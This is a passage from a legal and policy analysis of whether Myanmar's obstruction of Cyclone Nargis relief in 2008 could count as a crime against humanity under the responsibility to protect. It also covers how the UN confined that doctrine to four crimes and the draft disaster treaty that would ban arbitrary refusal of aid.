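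The Elements of Crimes narrow the test further. A state must "actively promote or encourage" the attack. A footnote recognizes that, in exceptional circumstances, a state can carry out its policy by deliberately failing to act, but only if the failure is "consciously aimed at encouraging such attack". The footnote also bars inferring a policy solely from the absence of government action. The drafters seem to have had in mind a government that stands aside while a militia massacres a village. The footnote fits the generals' conduct badly because there was no militia in the delta for them to encourage.

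A prosecutor would do better to leave out inaction and charge officials only for the seizures, the checkpoints and the aircraft they sent back. Even then, the Elements require judges to construe crimes against humanity strictly, a requirement Newton himself quotes. A strict judge could reasonably find that the policy was to keep foreigners out, and that officials knew it would cause suffering but did not aim to cause it.

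On these tests, the case for other inhumane acts is serious but would probably fail the International Criminal Court's policy requirement. It is considerably stronger under the older tribunals' law. The 2005 text names crimes against humanity without defining them, so a government invoking the doctrine could have relied on either body of law. Ford goes too far when he concludes that the existing law applies "seamlessly" to a government's failure to respond to a disaster. He is more convincing when he writes that nothing in his article amounts to a finding that crimes took place.

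States are now negotiating a convention on crimes against humanity, starting from the International Law Commission's 2019 draft articles, which would leave most of this unresolved. The draft repeats the Rome Statute's definition almost unchanged, including the policy clause and the passage on depriving people of food and medicine. It has no general rule on omissions. Superiors would be liable for failing to prevent or punish a crime only if their subordinates had committed it. The draft also has no equivalent of the Statute's Article 30, so national courts could apply their own rules on intent, and some would probably accept less than virtual certainty. The General Assembly has scheduled the treaty conference for 2028 and 2029, so states have time to change the definition if they want it to cover a blockade of relief more clearly.

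### What a finding would have justified

Even if blocking aid was clearly a crime, other states would still have had to decide how to respond. Barber (2009), in *The responsibility to protect the survivors of natural disaster*, concluded that Myanmar's restrictions "fell short" of what would justify military intervention. She accepted that force might be warranted if a refusal of aid were complete enough and the needs immense enough. Her conclusion is about force, so it is compatible with Ford's view that there was reason to believe the generals were committing a crime, and with Cohen's view that the Council should have used the doctrine as leverage.

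Ford believed the doctrine could have been invoked and that the aftermath of Nargis was the kind of situation the 2005 text was for, but he did not recommend an invasion. The text requires the Security Council's approval, and China would have vetoed a resolution. He accepted that not acting without the Council may have been correct, because the generals would probably have responded by shutting down the UN relief effort, on which hundreds of thousands of people depended.

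Myanmar's government had let in just enough aid to make intervention too risky. Ford found no sign that it had planned this, but he warned that another government could do so deliberately. Barber's standard has the same drawback, since a government could avoid the use of force against it just by letting in some aid.

Prosecution was the other possible response. Ford argued that if the Council ever invoked the doctrine to authorise coercion, it would have at least a moral obligation to refer the case to the International Criminal Court. Myanmar had not joined the Court, so a case would have needed such a referral or the generals' consent. In February 2009, *After the Storm* called for a referral, according to *Report Calls For Burma’s Leaders to be Investigated for Human Rights Abuses* (Emergency Relief Team (Burma) and Johns Hopkins Center for Public Health and Human Rights, 2009). Its evidence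 came from relief workers and survivors, who could describe the obstruction but not count the deaths it caused. Ramesh Thakur, who had opposed invoking the doctrine for the storm itself, wrote in E-International Relations that nobody should rule out charges against the top leaders once the emergency had passed. Ford thought the most likely venue was a mixed court of Burmese and foreign judges, but only after a change of government.

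This question arises because states decided in 2005 to make crimes the trigger for the responsibility to protect. Ford suspected that the decision was "a blessing in disguise", because criminal lawyers have established tests and could bring some order to the political decision about whether to intervene. deGuzman, in *When Are International Crimes Just Cause for War?*, calls it a mistake because she thinks the case for intervention should depend on how grave the harm is, not on whether it is a crime.

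Nargis gives deGuzman's argument some support. A starving family in the delta needed rice just as much whether the generals meant to harm it, knew they were harming it or had held up visas through carelessness. But her test would bring back the broad threshold of the 2001 report, which states had already declined to adopt. Ford's hope has had little more success. He, Bellamy and Newton started from the same short definition and largely the same events but reached three different conclusions about whether the generals had committed a crime.

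## How the UN confirmed the limit to four crimes after 2008

In May 2008, Edward Luck, the UN Secretary-General's special adviser on the responsibility to protect, had called the French proposal a misapplication of the doctrine. By the time he briefed a US Senate subcommittee on 17 June, the generals had partly opened the delta, and nobody was still asking the Security Council to impose aid. In his statement, *International Disaster Assistance* (Luck, 2008), he extended his judgment to a general rule that the doctrine did not cover "climate change, HIV/AIDs, or the effects of natural disasters". He said its scope should stay narrow unless member states decided otherwise.

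### Luck's case for a narrow scope

Luck wanted the doctrine to be "conceptually coherent, operationally sound, and politically sustainable". He said little about coherence, but the idea is presumably that each of the four crimes has perpetrators whom other states can warn, isolate or prosecute. This reasoning excludes the cyclone itself, because nobody can deter a storm, but it does not exclude a government that turns doctors away.

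He said a refusal of aid might be "morally repugnant" but was unlikely to be one of the four crimes, because a crime against humanity requires acts such as murder or extermination within a widespread or systematic attack. This was the hardest legal question about Nargis, and the UN's answer went no further than that definition. He did not mention other inhumane acts, the category Gareth Evans had relied on, or ask whether refusing aid could itself be the attack.

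His point about workability is only partly convincing. The doctrine's programmes are meant to stop governments from committing atrocities, and officials who watch for hate speech and militia training have no special skill in forecasting floods. But after a disaster, the task may be to change a government's mind, and the methods for that overlap with the doctrine's, which relies on diplomacy and regional organisations. Luck said Myanmar opened up because of the Secretary-General's personal diplomacy, pressure from the UN's relief chief and cooperation with ASEAN.

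His best reason was the doctrine's political survival. He called the agreement of 2005 "historic but fragile" and warned against stretching it beyond what the leaders had intended. Evans reported in March 2009 that several governments had "buyers' remorse" about their vote, and that some supporters feared an attempt to dilute the text when the General Assembly next discussed it. Evans thought this fear was somewhat overstated, but governments that already regretted the agreement were unlikely to extend it to natural disasters.

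Luck also told the senators that the UN must follow the collective decisions of its members, not the views of independent commissions or individual states. This ruled out both the ICISS disaster clause and the French proposal. He thought disaster victims still had recourse, since other standards on relief, displaced people and human rights already justified a vigorous response.

### Narrow scope, deep response

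Luck drafted Ban Ki-moon's January 2009 report on the doctrine, and it repeats his argument in nearly the same words. The report states that the responsibility to protect applies only to the four crimes "until Member States decide otherwise". It adds that extending the doctrine to HIV/AIDS, climate change or "the response to natural disasters" would undermine the consensus and stretch the concept "beyond recognition or operational utility".

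In June, Luck had excluded the *effects* of natural disasters, but in January Ban excluded the *response* to them. Kouchner had complained about the generals' response, so Ban's wording addressed his argument more directly. It did not settle whether a response could be bad enough to be a crime against humanity, which is one of the four crimes and would therefore be covered despite the exclusion.

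Ban described his approach as "narrow and deep", meaning that it limits the harms the doctrine covers but allows a wide choice of measures against them. For the four crimes, states could use anything from education and mediation to sanctions and, with the Council's approval, force. According to the United Nations' *99th plenary meeting* (2009), Ireland's ambassador later gave the examples of training officials in humanitarian law, building local mediation services, restricting travel and cutting the flow of arms.

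The depth of the response does not help cyclone survivors unless one of the four crimes is at issue. The presidential statement France finally sought in 2008 was about the mildest step the Council could take, but on Ban's reading, the doctrine gave no more support to it than to a landing by marines. The doctrine does include prevention, so if a government seemed likely to starve an ethnic minority after a flood, other states could invoke the doctrine before anyone had died.

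### The General Assembly debate of July 2009

The Assembly discussed Ban's report over four days in July 2009. This was the first formal debate on the doctrine since the World Summit, and 94 speakers took part on behalf of 180 member states and two observers. The Assembly's president, Miguel d'Escoto Brockmann of Nicaragua, was hostile to it. In a note circulated before the debate, he questioned whether the international community had accepted any responsibility, and he invited Noam Chomsky, a long-standing critic of Western policy, to address the delegates.

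The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect analysed all 94 statements and found that Venezuela, Cuba, Sudan and Nicaragua tried to roll back the 2005 commitment, while almost everyone else refused to reopen it. Supporters who might have liked a broader doctrine had good reason not to ask for one, because negotiating to add disasters could also have weakened the passages on genocide.

The Centre also found states "united" on limiting the doctrine to the four crimes. It campaigns for the doctrine and so had an interest in showing agreement, but the official records largely support its finding. Governments agreed on the limit for different reasons.

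Many states feared intervention. Egypt, speaking for the 118 members of the Non-Aligned Movement, worried that states might abuse the doctrine by expanding it beyond the four crimes, according to the United Nations' *97th plenary meeting* (2009). In the United Nations' *98th plenary meeting* (2009), Pakistan's ambassador said that "anything beyond this should not be considered" and described the third pillar as the old right of intervention under a new name. China's ambassador, Liu Zhenmin, who had resisted the French proposal in the Council in May 2008, said in *Statement by Ambassador Liu Zhenmin* (Liu, 2009) that "No state should expand on the concept or make arbitrary interpretations."

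Supporters of the doctrine wanted to start applying it. The Philippines' ambassador warned that trying to expand its coverage before states had put it into practice would "only delay, if not derail" the work. South Africa agreed with Ban that the doctrine did not apply to "HIV and AIDS, climate change, natural disasters and so on". Brazil quoted Ban's sentence on the subject and said the Assembly had no mandate to change the boundaries leaders had set.

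Ireland gave the fullest argument for keeping the limit. Its ambassador admitted that the suffering after natural disasters or epidemics made broadening the doctrine "very tempting", but argued that states could already respond with development aid, relief and human rights monitoring. A broader doctrine, the ambassador said, would be harder to use and might look like "a cure for all ills". This argument is persuasive where a government accepts help, but less so for a case like Myanmar, where relief was available and the government would not let it in.

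Fourteen months after the cyclone, Myanmar's delegate also agreed with Ban. According to the United Nations' *Delegates Weigh Legal Merits of Responsibility to Protect Concept*, he praised the duty to act on the four crimes and said it did not extend to "calamities such as HIV/AIDS, climate change or natural disasters". His government, which had kept out aid workers, could defend its position by repeating the Secretary-General's list.

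Only France voiced a reservation about disasters. Its delegate, Jean-Pierre Lacroix, welcomed a report "strictly confining" the doctrine to the four crimes, but said France would remain vigilant about natural disasters in which a government deliberately refused to help its people or ask for aid, so that the world did not "only look on helplessly". According to the United Nations record, he attached no proposal to this. He also credited the doctrine's emergence to the right of humanitarian intervention that France and Kouchner had formulated, which must have confirmed the suspicions of delegations like Pakistan's.

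The agreement was a little less exact than the Centre suggests. Norway's delegate endorsed a collective responsibility in the event of "genocide and other large-scale killing" that governments had proved "powerless or unwilling" to prevent. This is the High-level Panel's 2004 wording, not the 2005 text, though it doesn't cover cyclones either. Guatemala's ambassador pointed out that not all states defined the four crimes in the same way. States had agreed on the list of crimes but not entirely on what each one covered, so the list alone could not settle whether blocking aid after a disaster was a crime against humanity.

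On 14 September 2009 the Assembly adopted a modest resolution, 63/308, without a vote. The resolution, which the United Nations yearbook for 2009 prints in full, has two operative paragraphs. In the first, the Assembly "takes note" of Ban's report and the debate, and in the second it decides to continue considering the subject. Guatemala had hoped for something like a set of rules for applying the doctrine.

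So the Assembly never adopted Ban's sentence on disasters. The sentence gets its authority from the 2005 text it is based on and from the governments that repeated or welcomed it in July. That is probably enough for a political commitment, because the governments that made the commitment determine its meaning by what they accept.

### Whether Nargis caused the narrowing

Junk gives two accounts of how the cyclone affected the doctrine. The first is that it mainly returned the responsibility to protect "to its roots" by centring it again on the four crimes. The second is that states had already settled their dispute over the doctrine's scope by 2005, and the Myanmar case gave sceptics a chance to reaffirm the outcome.

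The second account is better. Governments had already limited the doctrine to four crimes in 2005, and many of those that opposed the French proposal had similar reservations then. If the doctrine began with the ICISS report, it originally included disasters, so limiting it to four crimes was hardly a return to its roots. Luck and Ban excluded HIV/AIDS and climate change along with disasters, although Kouchner's proposal had concerned neither. Luck had taken up his post in February 2008 to build consensus, and he would probably have argued for a narrow scope even if the storm had missed Myanmar.

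But Nargis did lead UN officials and governments to exclude natural disasters explicitly, and it gave them an example to cite. The leaders of 2005 had listed the crimes and left everything else unmentioned. Junk found that speakers at a parliamentary hearing at the UN in November 2008 were already using Myanmar to show when not to invoke the doctrine, and a summary of the International Law Commission's discussions in July 2010 records a mention of Myanmar as "a model to be avoided". A minister who repeated Kouchner's argument today would have to overcome these statements as well as the original list.

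Junk searched the Assembly's records for the two sessions after the cyclone and found that nobody took up the arguments for applying the doctrine to Myanmar or to natural disasters in general. Lacroix's reservation, from the same period, comes close to an exception, but he did not claim that the doctrine covered disasters.

The other route, through crimes against humanity, stayed open. In his talk of March 2009, Evans said that natural disasters "as such" were outside the doctrine but could come within it if mass atrocity crimes were also involved. He thought Myanmar could have become such a case but had not, because the generals eventually cooperated. He added that the argument would be very relevant if a government's response to some future emergency amounted to "the reckless infliction of great suffering". Evans opposed any widening of the doctrine, so his view suggests that the limit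 confirmed in 2009 excludes disasters as a category, but that the doctrine can still apply to some governments that mishandle them.

### Libya and the loss of trust

In 2009 Venezuela's ambassador asked who would make sure that the doctrine did not serve as a pretext for powerful countries to intervene in weak ones. Many governments thought this happened in Libya in 2011. That March, the Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians there, as Muammar Gaddafi's forces advanced on the rebel city of Benghazi. China and Russia abstained. NATO bombed Libya for seven months, until the rebels had overthrown and killed Gaddafi.

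China's delegate said in the *General Assembly Debate Statement* (2011) that protecting civilians did not entitle anyone to "engage in regime change" or join a civil war. That October, Russia and China vetoed a resolution on Syria, and Russia's ambassador referred to the Libyan experience. In November, Brazil proposed that states also accept a "responsibility while protecting", with stricter tests before the Council authorised force and closer monitoring afterwards.

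Governments objected to how far NATO had gone and to the lack of any check on it once the Council had voted. They were not disputing the doctrine's scope, since an attack on the people of Benghazi would have come within the four crimes on almost any reading. But such distrust also makes a wider scope harder to accept, because every harm added to the list is another possible ground for using force.

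China opposed widening the list before the intervention in Libya. At a UN dialogue in 2014, it asked all parties to "refrain from expanding the norm", but Liu had said almost the same thing in 2009. Libya probably gave governments that already opposed any widening a stronger reason to do so.

Libya also bears on Luck's claim that a narrow doctrine would survive better. The refusal to apply the doctrine to Nargis did not stop the Council from acting on Libya three years later, which fits his view. But the doctrine then lost a great deal of trust in a quarrel over the use of force in Libya, a case well within its scope, and keeping disasters out could not prevent that.

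### Climate change, epidemics and starvation

Most proposals for a wider doctrine have borrowed its ideas without trying to add to the four crimes, as Lloyd Axworthy and Allan Rock did for climate change. Evans found their argument fairly persuasive but thought it dangerous to make in the doctrine's name. He complained that their several pages on climate change weakened the footnote in which they limited the doctrine itself to atrocities. He also mocked a suggestion by a former Canadian foreign minister, presumably Axworthy, that the doctrine should protect the Inuit from a warming climate.

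Some governments were willing to use similar ideas under other names. Brazil insisted on the four crimes but wanted "non-indifference", meaning aid and long-term cooperation, to apply to disasters, hunger and epidemics. Sri Lanka's delegate said that any attempt to broaden the doctrine would add to existing fears, then said that "responsible sovereignty" should also apply to nuclear disarmament and counter-terrorism. These delegations resisted linking new subjects to the third pillar.

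HIV/AIDS was the epidemic that Luck and Ban had in mind. Covid-19 later killed millions of people, some of them in countries whose governments denied or badly mishandled the disease, but states still did not add epidemics to the list.

Forced delivery of aid came up again over Syria, where the government was besieging towns and blocking food. Junk describes a few people who advocated using force to break the sieges in 2014, and Chinese scholars who cited Myanmar as evidence that threatening force does not help. Syria's legal position differed from Myanmar's because Syria was at war. In February 2014 the Security Council condemned the starvation of civilians as a method of combat, which can be a war crime. Blocking food to a besieged town may therefore fall under the existing doctrine, while blocking it after a flood in peacetime does so only if the refusal amounts to a crime against humanity.

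Luis Peral, a researcher at the EU's security studies institute, suggested avoiding the doctrine in such cases. As Junk recounts, he wanted states to rely on a customary principle of meeting the basic needs of deprived populations "whatever the causes of such deprivation", and to leave accusations of crimes for later. This would suit disasters well, because outsiders could press for access without first calling the government criminal. But it is hard to show that states accept such a principle when the government concerned refuses access.

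The list has not changed since. Most speakers in the General Assembly's July 2026 debate reaffirmed the 2005 paragraphs. Some raised concerns about AI, but these, like António Guterres's remarks on cyberattacks in his 2025 report, were mainly about new means of committing atrocities or waging war. An atrocity committed with new tools needs no change to the list, and states can already use the doctrine's wide range of measures to work on preventing one.

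### What a formal widening would require

Luck and Ban both wrote that the limit holds until member states decide otherwise, but neither explained how states would make that decision. Because the commitment is part of a General Assembly resolution, the obvious method is to pass another resolution. That would not require amending the Charter, and no state has a veto in the Assembly.

It would be hard to find enough votes in the General Assembly for a wider version of the doctrine. Under Article 18 of the Charter, recommendations on international peace and security need a two-thirds majority of the members voting. In 2009 the Non-Aligned Movement had 118 of the UN's 192 members, so if every state voted, that majority would have had to include more than fifty of the movement's members. Even then, a bare two-thirds would not achieve much. The 2005 text carries weight because every government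 accepted it, whereas a government that had voted against a wider version could say it had promised nothing.

To add disasters to the list, negotiators would also have to agree how to use the test of manifest failure, which applies to governments that fail to protect people from crimes. They would have to decide how many people must be in danger, whether a government that is merely too poor to cope meets the test, and what counts as an unreasonable refusal of help. A clause on AI systems would raise the same questions.

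A new text might apply only the first two pillars to disasters, leaving out coercion. Governments such as Brazil's could perhaps accept that. But it would add little in a case like Nargis, where other states were already offering help and the generals were refusing it. And the Security Council can already impose aid if it has the votes.

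## The duty to accept disaster aid, from 2008 to the current treaty talks

When the UN confined the responsibility to protect to four crimes, disaster survivors were left with the ordinary law on relief. Under that law, outsiders needed the government's consent, which was the issue in Myanmar, and no treaty with worldwide membership clearly obliged a government to give it. The International Law Commission, a UN body of 34 legal experts that drafts rules for states to consider, had begun working on disasters in June 2007, eleven months before Nargis. Its work has led to negotiations on a binding treaty, and the main conference opens in Manila in January 2027.

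The most contested rule in the Commission's draft is that a government may not refuse outside help "arbitrarily". If the rule had been binding in 2008, Myanmar's generals would almost certainly have broken it, but it would not have given France the right to land boats there.

### Why the Commission left the doctrine out

The Commission first debated the subject in July 2008, about ten weeks after the cyclone. Eduardo Valencia-Ospina, who was preparing the drafts, warned that it was unclear what rights the responsibility to protect would give other states in a disaster, or what would trigger them. Members were divided (International Law Commission, 2008). Some saw no compelling reason not to extend the doctrine to disasters. Others pointed out that the 2005 text lists only the four crimes, or thought the doctrine was still mainly a political and moral idea. A few suggested that the Commission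 could write its rules without settling the question.

Members also disagreed about whether anyone had a right to impose aid on an unwilling state. Several doubted it, because states had not acted as if such a right existed and powerful states could easily abuse it. Others preferred to speak of a right to *provide* aid, relying on a 1986 judgment in which the International Court of Justice held that strictly humanitarian aid to people in another country is not unlawful intervention. One member suggested that a state that cannot give its people timely relief must have an obligation to seek it elsewhere, and this idea outlasted both positions.

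Governments were also divided that autumn. Valencia-Ospina's *Second report on the protection of persons in the event of disasters* (2009) listed China, India and Japan among those unsure that the doctrine was relevant, while the Nordic countries, Poland and Portugal did not want the Commission barred from considering it. The report also quoted Ban Ki-moon's new statement that the doctrine did not cover the response to natural disasters. According to the International Law Commission's *Protection of persons in the event of disasters*, members agreed with Valencia-Ospina in July 2009 that the doctrine did not apply, though some wanted to keep the question open for the future. Ban's statement thus helped settle the matter among the lawyers before the General Assembly debated it.

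Valencia-Ospina also assured members that a violation of survivors' rights would not by itself justify forcible intervention. Without that assurance, governments that had resisted Kouchner would probably have resisted the whole project. Out of the same caution, the Commission gave the affected state a "duty" to protect people in a disaster, because the word "responsibility" could be "misunderstood given its use in other contexts".

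### What the draft articles require

The International Law Commission provisionally adopted the two most disputed rules, on seeking aid and on refusing it, in August 2011. It adopted the full set of 18 articles in June 2016 and recommended that states turn them into a convention. The text and official commentary are in the Commission's *Draft articles on the protection of persons in the event of disasters* (2016).

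Article 3 defines a disaster as a "calamitous event or series of events" that causes widespread loss of life, great suffering, mass displacement, or large-scale damage to property or the environment, and thereby seriously disrupts "the functioning of society". An earthquake in an uninhabited desert doesn't qualify because it causes none of these harms. Nor does a warehouse fire that destroys a fortune in goods but leaves daily life undisturbed. The Commission meant to exclude political and economic crises.

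The definition of a disaster does not depend on its cause. The Commission thought it would be artificial to separate natural from human-made disasters, since cutting down forests, for example, can make floods worse. Unlike the four crimes, the definition therefore does not require a perpetrator, and it could arguably include an AI catastrophe.

Article 10 requires the affected state to protect people and provide relief, and gives it the primary role in directing that relief. Under Article 11, it must seek outside help "to the extent that" the disaster manifestly exceeds its national capacity. A government with enough rice but no helicopters would therefore have to seek helicopters. The state can choose whom to approach. The Commission wrote "seek" instead of "request" because a request might imply that the government had consented in advance to whatever aid others sent, whereas seeking help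 starts a negotiation.

Under Article 12, other states may offer aid, and the affected state cannot treat a proper offer as interference in its internal affairs. Nobody has to offer aid, and the affected state does not have to accept every offer. Article 13 requires the affected state's consent for outside aid, but that consent "shall not be withheld arbitrarily". The state must also, whenever possible, announce its decision on an offer in good time.

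A government can also obstruct aid after agreeing to it. Article 14 allows it to set conditions, but these must take account of the survivors' needs and the quality of the aid. Article 15 requires it to ease the entry of relief workers and goods, including through visas, work permits, customs rules and freedom of movement.

### When a refusal is arbitrary

The articles do not define "arbitrarily". In its commentary, the Commission says that each case depends on its facts but gives three situations in which a refusal is not arbitrary:

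- the state is able and willing to respond adequately with its own resources;
- it has accepted appropriate and sufficient aid from someone else;
- the offer does not meet the draft's own standards, for example because the donor would discriminate among survivors or would not be neutral.

If none of these applies, and no other help is available, the Commission sees a "strong inference" that the refusal is arbitrary. It encourages governments to give reasons, and silence may count against them. Delay can also be arbitrary, so a government cannot avoid the rule by leaving visa applications unanswered.

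The Commission also draws on guidance that the lawyers Akande and Gillard prepared for the UN's relief office. Under their test, a refusal of aid is arbitrary if it leads the state to break its other international obligations, goes beyond what is necessary and proportionate, or is unreasonable, unjust or unpredictable. They were writing about armed conflict, but the Commission thought the underlying question was much the same after a disaster.

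These tests are reasonably clear for a government that does nothing and lets nobody in, but harder to apply to one that is doing something. Outsiders then have to judge whether its response is "adequate", and the government may be keeping out the people who could tell them. The inference from silence helps a little, because a government that refuses aid and gives no evidence that it can cope should not get the benefit of the doubt.

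### Who decides, and what follows a breach

The draft articles don't give any court or committee the job of deciding whether a state must accept aid. The affected state makes the first assessment of how bad the disaster is and whether it can cope, and it must do so in good faith. Other governments can disagree, but their view would be only an opinion. The International Court of Justice could rule only if both sides had accepted its jurisdiction, and a judgment would probably come years after the survivors needed food.

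The draft sets no penalties either, so the general law on state responsibility would apply. A state that breaks an international obligation must stop and make good the damage. Under the Commission's 2001 rules on this subject, a state specially injured by the breach may also take countermeasures, such as suspending its obligations under a trade agreement, but may not use force. It is doubtful that a government whose offer of aid was refused has been injured in this sense, because the people who suffer are the other state's population. Where an obligation protects a common interest, other states can demand that the breach end, but lawyers disagree about whether they can take countermeasures.

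Even when a state refuses aid arbitrarily, the first paragraph of Article 13 still requires its consent, so a foreign navy that delivered rice anyway would also be breaking the law. The Security Council can authorise aid without that consent. In July 2014 it allowed UN agencies to take aid into Syria through four border crossings, with notice to the government but without its permission. A Russian veto ended that arrangement in July 2023. The draft articles would not make the Council any more likely to authorise aid this way after a disaster.

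### Myanmar's conduct in May 2008 under the draft rules

The draft articles did not exist in 2008 and are still not binding. Applied to Nargis, they give clearer answers than the law on crimes against humanity did.

| Draft article | What happened in 2008 | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 3: definition of disaster | About 140,000 dead or missing; 2.4 million severely affected | A disaster on any reading |
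| 9: reducing risk, including early warning | No wide alert despite Indian forecasts | Probable breach |
| 11: seeking outside help | Appeal to the UN on 6 May, but resistance to foreign staff and helicopters | Partial compliance |
| 13: no arbitrary refusal | Rescue teams turned away; visas delayed or refused | Breach until at least 23 May |
| 14: conditions based on need | Aid to pass through the government's hands | Breach where this kept aid from survivors |
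| 15: visas, customs and movement | Foreigners barred from the delta for three weeks | Clear breach |

The government's best defence under Article 13 would have been that it could cope alone. It had seven helicopters at work by 8 May, and a few days later the World Food Programme estimated that only a tenth of the necessary aid was getting in. No one could have believed in good faith that this was adequate.

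The government could also have argued that it was accepting enough aid from others. This was untrue in early May but more plausible by June, because the relief effort under ASEAN had begun and helicopters were on their way to the delta. If those other aircraft were enough, the government could then have turned away the American ships without acting arbitrarily, since the rule protects survivors' access to help and gives no particular donor a right to provide it.

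The draft allows for military relief personnel but also requires aid to be neutral. The generals could have argued that France's offer of aid from a naval ship was not neutral while its foreign minister was asking the Security Council to impose aid. That is a fair objection to the ship, but it does not justify making UN staff wait for visas or keeping doctors out of the countryside.

A lawyer using these rules would not have to prove the weakest points in the case for a crime against humanity: that people died because of the restrictions, that the generals knew people would die, and that they were attacking their own population. The failure to warn people about the storm was probably not a crime, but it could breach the duty to reduce risk.

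The draft is less useful in the case of the soldiers who confiscated food from Burmese volunteers. Articles 13 to 15 concern external assistance, so only the general duty to protect people in Article 10 would cover this conduct.

Existing human rights law would have been a poor substitute for the draft articles, which directly state an obligation to issue visas. The Commission bases the duty to accept aid partly on the right to life in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Myanmar had not joined. Myanmar was a party to the Convention on the Rights of the Child, but a lawyer would have had to argue that a child's general right to life obliged the government to issue visas.

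### What governments object to

China's *Proposed amendments to the draft articles on the protection of persons* would delete the ban on arbitrarily refusing aid. China would also replace the affected state's duty to seek help with wording that it "may" do so, and let that state decide whether it can cope. Under these amendments, Myanmar would have had no duty to accept aid in 2008.

China's first objection is that the ban on arbitrary refusals is ambiguous and that other states could abuse it to interfere. China says the Commission never explains how to decide whether a refusal is arbitrary. This is exaggerated, since the commentary gives three situations and a presumption, but the articles themselves include none of them. Negotiators could answer much of the complaint by moving these tests into the treaty.

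China also argues, more persuasively, that the ban has little basis in existing law. The Commission relies heavily on expert resolutions and on principles for displaced people that are not binding. But states write treaties partly to create new obligations, so the lack of earlier practice does not justify leaving the rule out, though it is a reason to negotiate carefully.

Finally, China doubts that negotiators can copy a rule from the law of war into the law on disasters. It concedes that the duty not to refuse relief arbitrarily in armed conflict is "increasingly gaining international recognition". If a government has that duty during a war, it is hard to see why it should be freer to refuse food in peacetime.

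Several other states also had reservations. The footnotes record that Algeria wanted to remove the word "arbitrarily", that Iran feared political judgments, and that Brazil thought the term lacked legal certainty. Russia thought the article should express a moral and political duty without legal consequences. Even Britain, which had demanded access to the delta in 2008, warned that arbitrariness would be hard to establish because accepting aid involves difficult economic, logistical and diplomatic questions. South Africa and Cuba wanted the affected state to judge its own capacity.

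Some of these fears are about intervention more than relief. Brazil's *Protection of persons in the event of disasters* (2025) proposes a preamble under which disaster aid may "never justify, excuse or facilitate" intervention in another state's domestic affairs. Survivors would lose very little, because the draft articles already give no right to use force, and the preamble might make the duty to accept aid easier to agree on. The first of the Commission's three situations should also reassure governments such as India's, which declined foreign aid after the 2004 tsunami, because it lets a state refuse aid if it can look after its people.

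Other states want to keep the draft largely as it is. The European Union, in its *Proposals for amendments to the Draft Articles of the International Law Commission*, welcomes the articles as an important contribution to disaster law. Lagdameo (2024), in *Oral report of the Chair of the Working Group*, also records general support from several delegations, at least one of which said that a state's primary role in relief includes an obligation to seek help when it needs it. Another delegation preferred the term "requesting State" to "affected State", but a treaty that applied only to states that had asked for help would not bind a state that refused it.

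### The treaty talks

After the Commission finished in 2016, the General Assembly discussed what to do with the draft for eight years. In December 2024 it decided, in Resolution 79/128, to negotiate a legally binding instrument by the end of 2027. The draft resolution, *Protection of persons in the event of disasters* (UN General Assembly, 2024), had more than forty sponsors, including Bangladesh, Germany, Nigeria and Thailand. They added that the decision was "without prejudice to the legal effects of any particular provisions". Negotiators can therefore write a binding treaty in which some articles only encourage states to act. Israel had already suggested replacing "shall" with "should" in several articles, including the one on seeking help.

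A year later, the Assembly set the dates in Resolution 80/169. According to the United Nations, the conference will meet in Manila from 25 January to 12 February 2027 and can resume for two weeks in August. A working group met in April 2026 to combine the draft articles and governments' amendments into one text, and a preparatory committee met from 31 August to 4 September. The Platform on Disaster Displacement (2026) counted 45 submissions by June. Syria's previous government had kept aid from besieged towns. The country took part in the talks for the first time in September, Alzuhairi (2026) reported for the state news agency in *Syria joins UN talks on landmark disaster protection convention*.

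The United Nations' *Proposals for amendments* lists France and the United States, but not Myanmar, among the governments that have sent in proposals. The United States sent its own after the preparatory committee had met.

A treaty of some kind seems likely, because even China describes the decision to negotiate as positive. The ban on arbitrary refusal is much less certain to survive in binding form, because the organisers want consensus, which gives the ban's opponents a good deal of power. A government that expects to refuse aid can also stay out of the treaty, but the ban could still be useful against it. In 2008 ASEAN's ministers persuaded Myanmar to let aid in by offering it a way it could accept, and a rule that most of Myanmar's neighbours had accepted would have given the ministers another argument.

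### Cyclone Mocha and the 2025 earthquake

Myanmar has had several more major disasters since the army seized power again in 2021. Cyclone Mocha struck Rakhine State, in the west of the country, on 14 May 2023. The military authorities counted about 145 dead, most of them Rohingya, a Muslim minority that the army drove out of the country in huge numbers in 2017. The opposition put the toll above 400. The UN appealed for $333 million to help 1.6 million people. In early June the authorities suspended aid organisations' travel permits in Rakhine and withdrew their approval of plans to distribute relief.

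In 2008 the generals first refused aid, then relented. After Mocha they tightened restrictions when the relief effort was already under way. This would have been hard to defend under Article 13, since they had no comparable relief operation of their own.

Mocha was in one respect a better case for the responsibility to protect than Nargis. Many of the victims were Rohingya, a persecuted ethnic group, and The Gambia had accused Myanmar of genocide against them before the International Court of Justice in 2019. A government could have argued that withholding food and shelter from the Rohingya was part of one of the four crimes, without claiming that the doctrine covers disasters. No government is known to have proposed imposing relief on that basis. The lower death toll may partly explain this, as may the certainty that China and Russia would object in the Security Council.

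The army behaved differently after the magnitude 7.7 earthquake of 28 March 2025, which killed more than 3,700 people around Mandalay and Sagaing, by the official count. Min Aung Hlaing, the head of the junta, appealed the same day for help from any country or organisation. Rescue teams from China, India, Russia and several ASEAN members arrived within days. Taiwan also had a team ready, but the junta never invited it. Under the draft articles, leaving Taiwan out would not have been arbitrary if the other teams were enough.

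Myanmar was in a civil war, and even after the appeal, relief workers had trouble reaching areas that the opposition held. The army kept bombing, and the UN human rights office counted more than a hundred attacks in the two weeks after the earthquake, many of them after the army had declared a ceasefire. On 1 April soldiers opened fire as a Chinese Red Cross convoy approached, in what the army called a warning. A government can thus accept aid and then obstruct its delivery, so the duties in Article 15 are at least as important as the rule on consent.

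Again, no government is known to have proposed delivering the relief by force under the doctrine. After the 2021 coup, protesters had carried placards asking for the responsibility to protect, and campaigners have invoked it many times since, but both were responding to the army's killing of civilians.

The civil war also changes which law applies. As in Syria, it makes the doctrine easier to invoke, because blocking relief can be a war crime. But the draft articles do not apply where the law of war already governs the response. China wants to go further and exclude "armed conflict and situations related to armed conflict" from the definition of a disaster. Myanmar's generals could then claim that the treaty did not apply to the 2025 earthquake in the areas they were bombing, even where the law of war had no rule on visas and permits for relief workers.

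## Whether an AI catastrophe could count as one of the four crimes

The draft disaster treaty would apply to almost any calamity, whatever its cause, but the responsibility to protect applies only if someone is committing one of the four crimes or is likely to. The doctrine would therefore cover an AI catastrophe only because of what people did before or after it, and other governments would have to look mainly at what officials and engineers knew and intended.

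### How governments and scholars have connected the doctrine to AI

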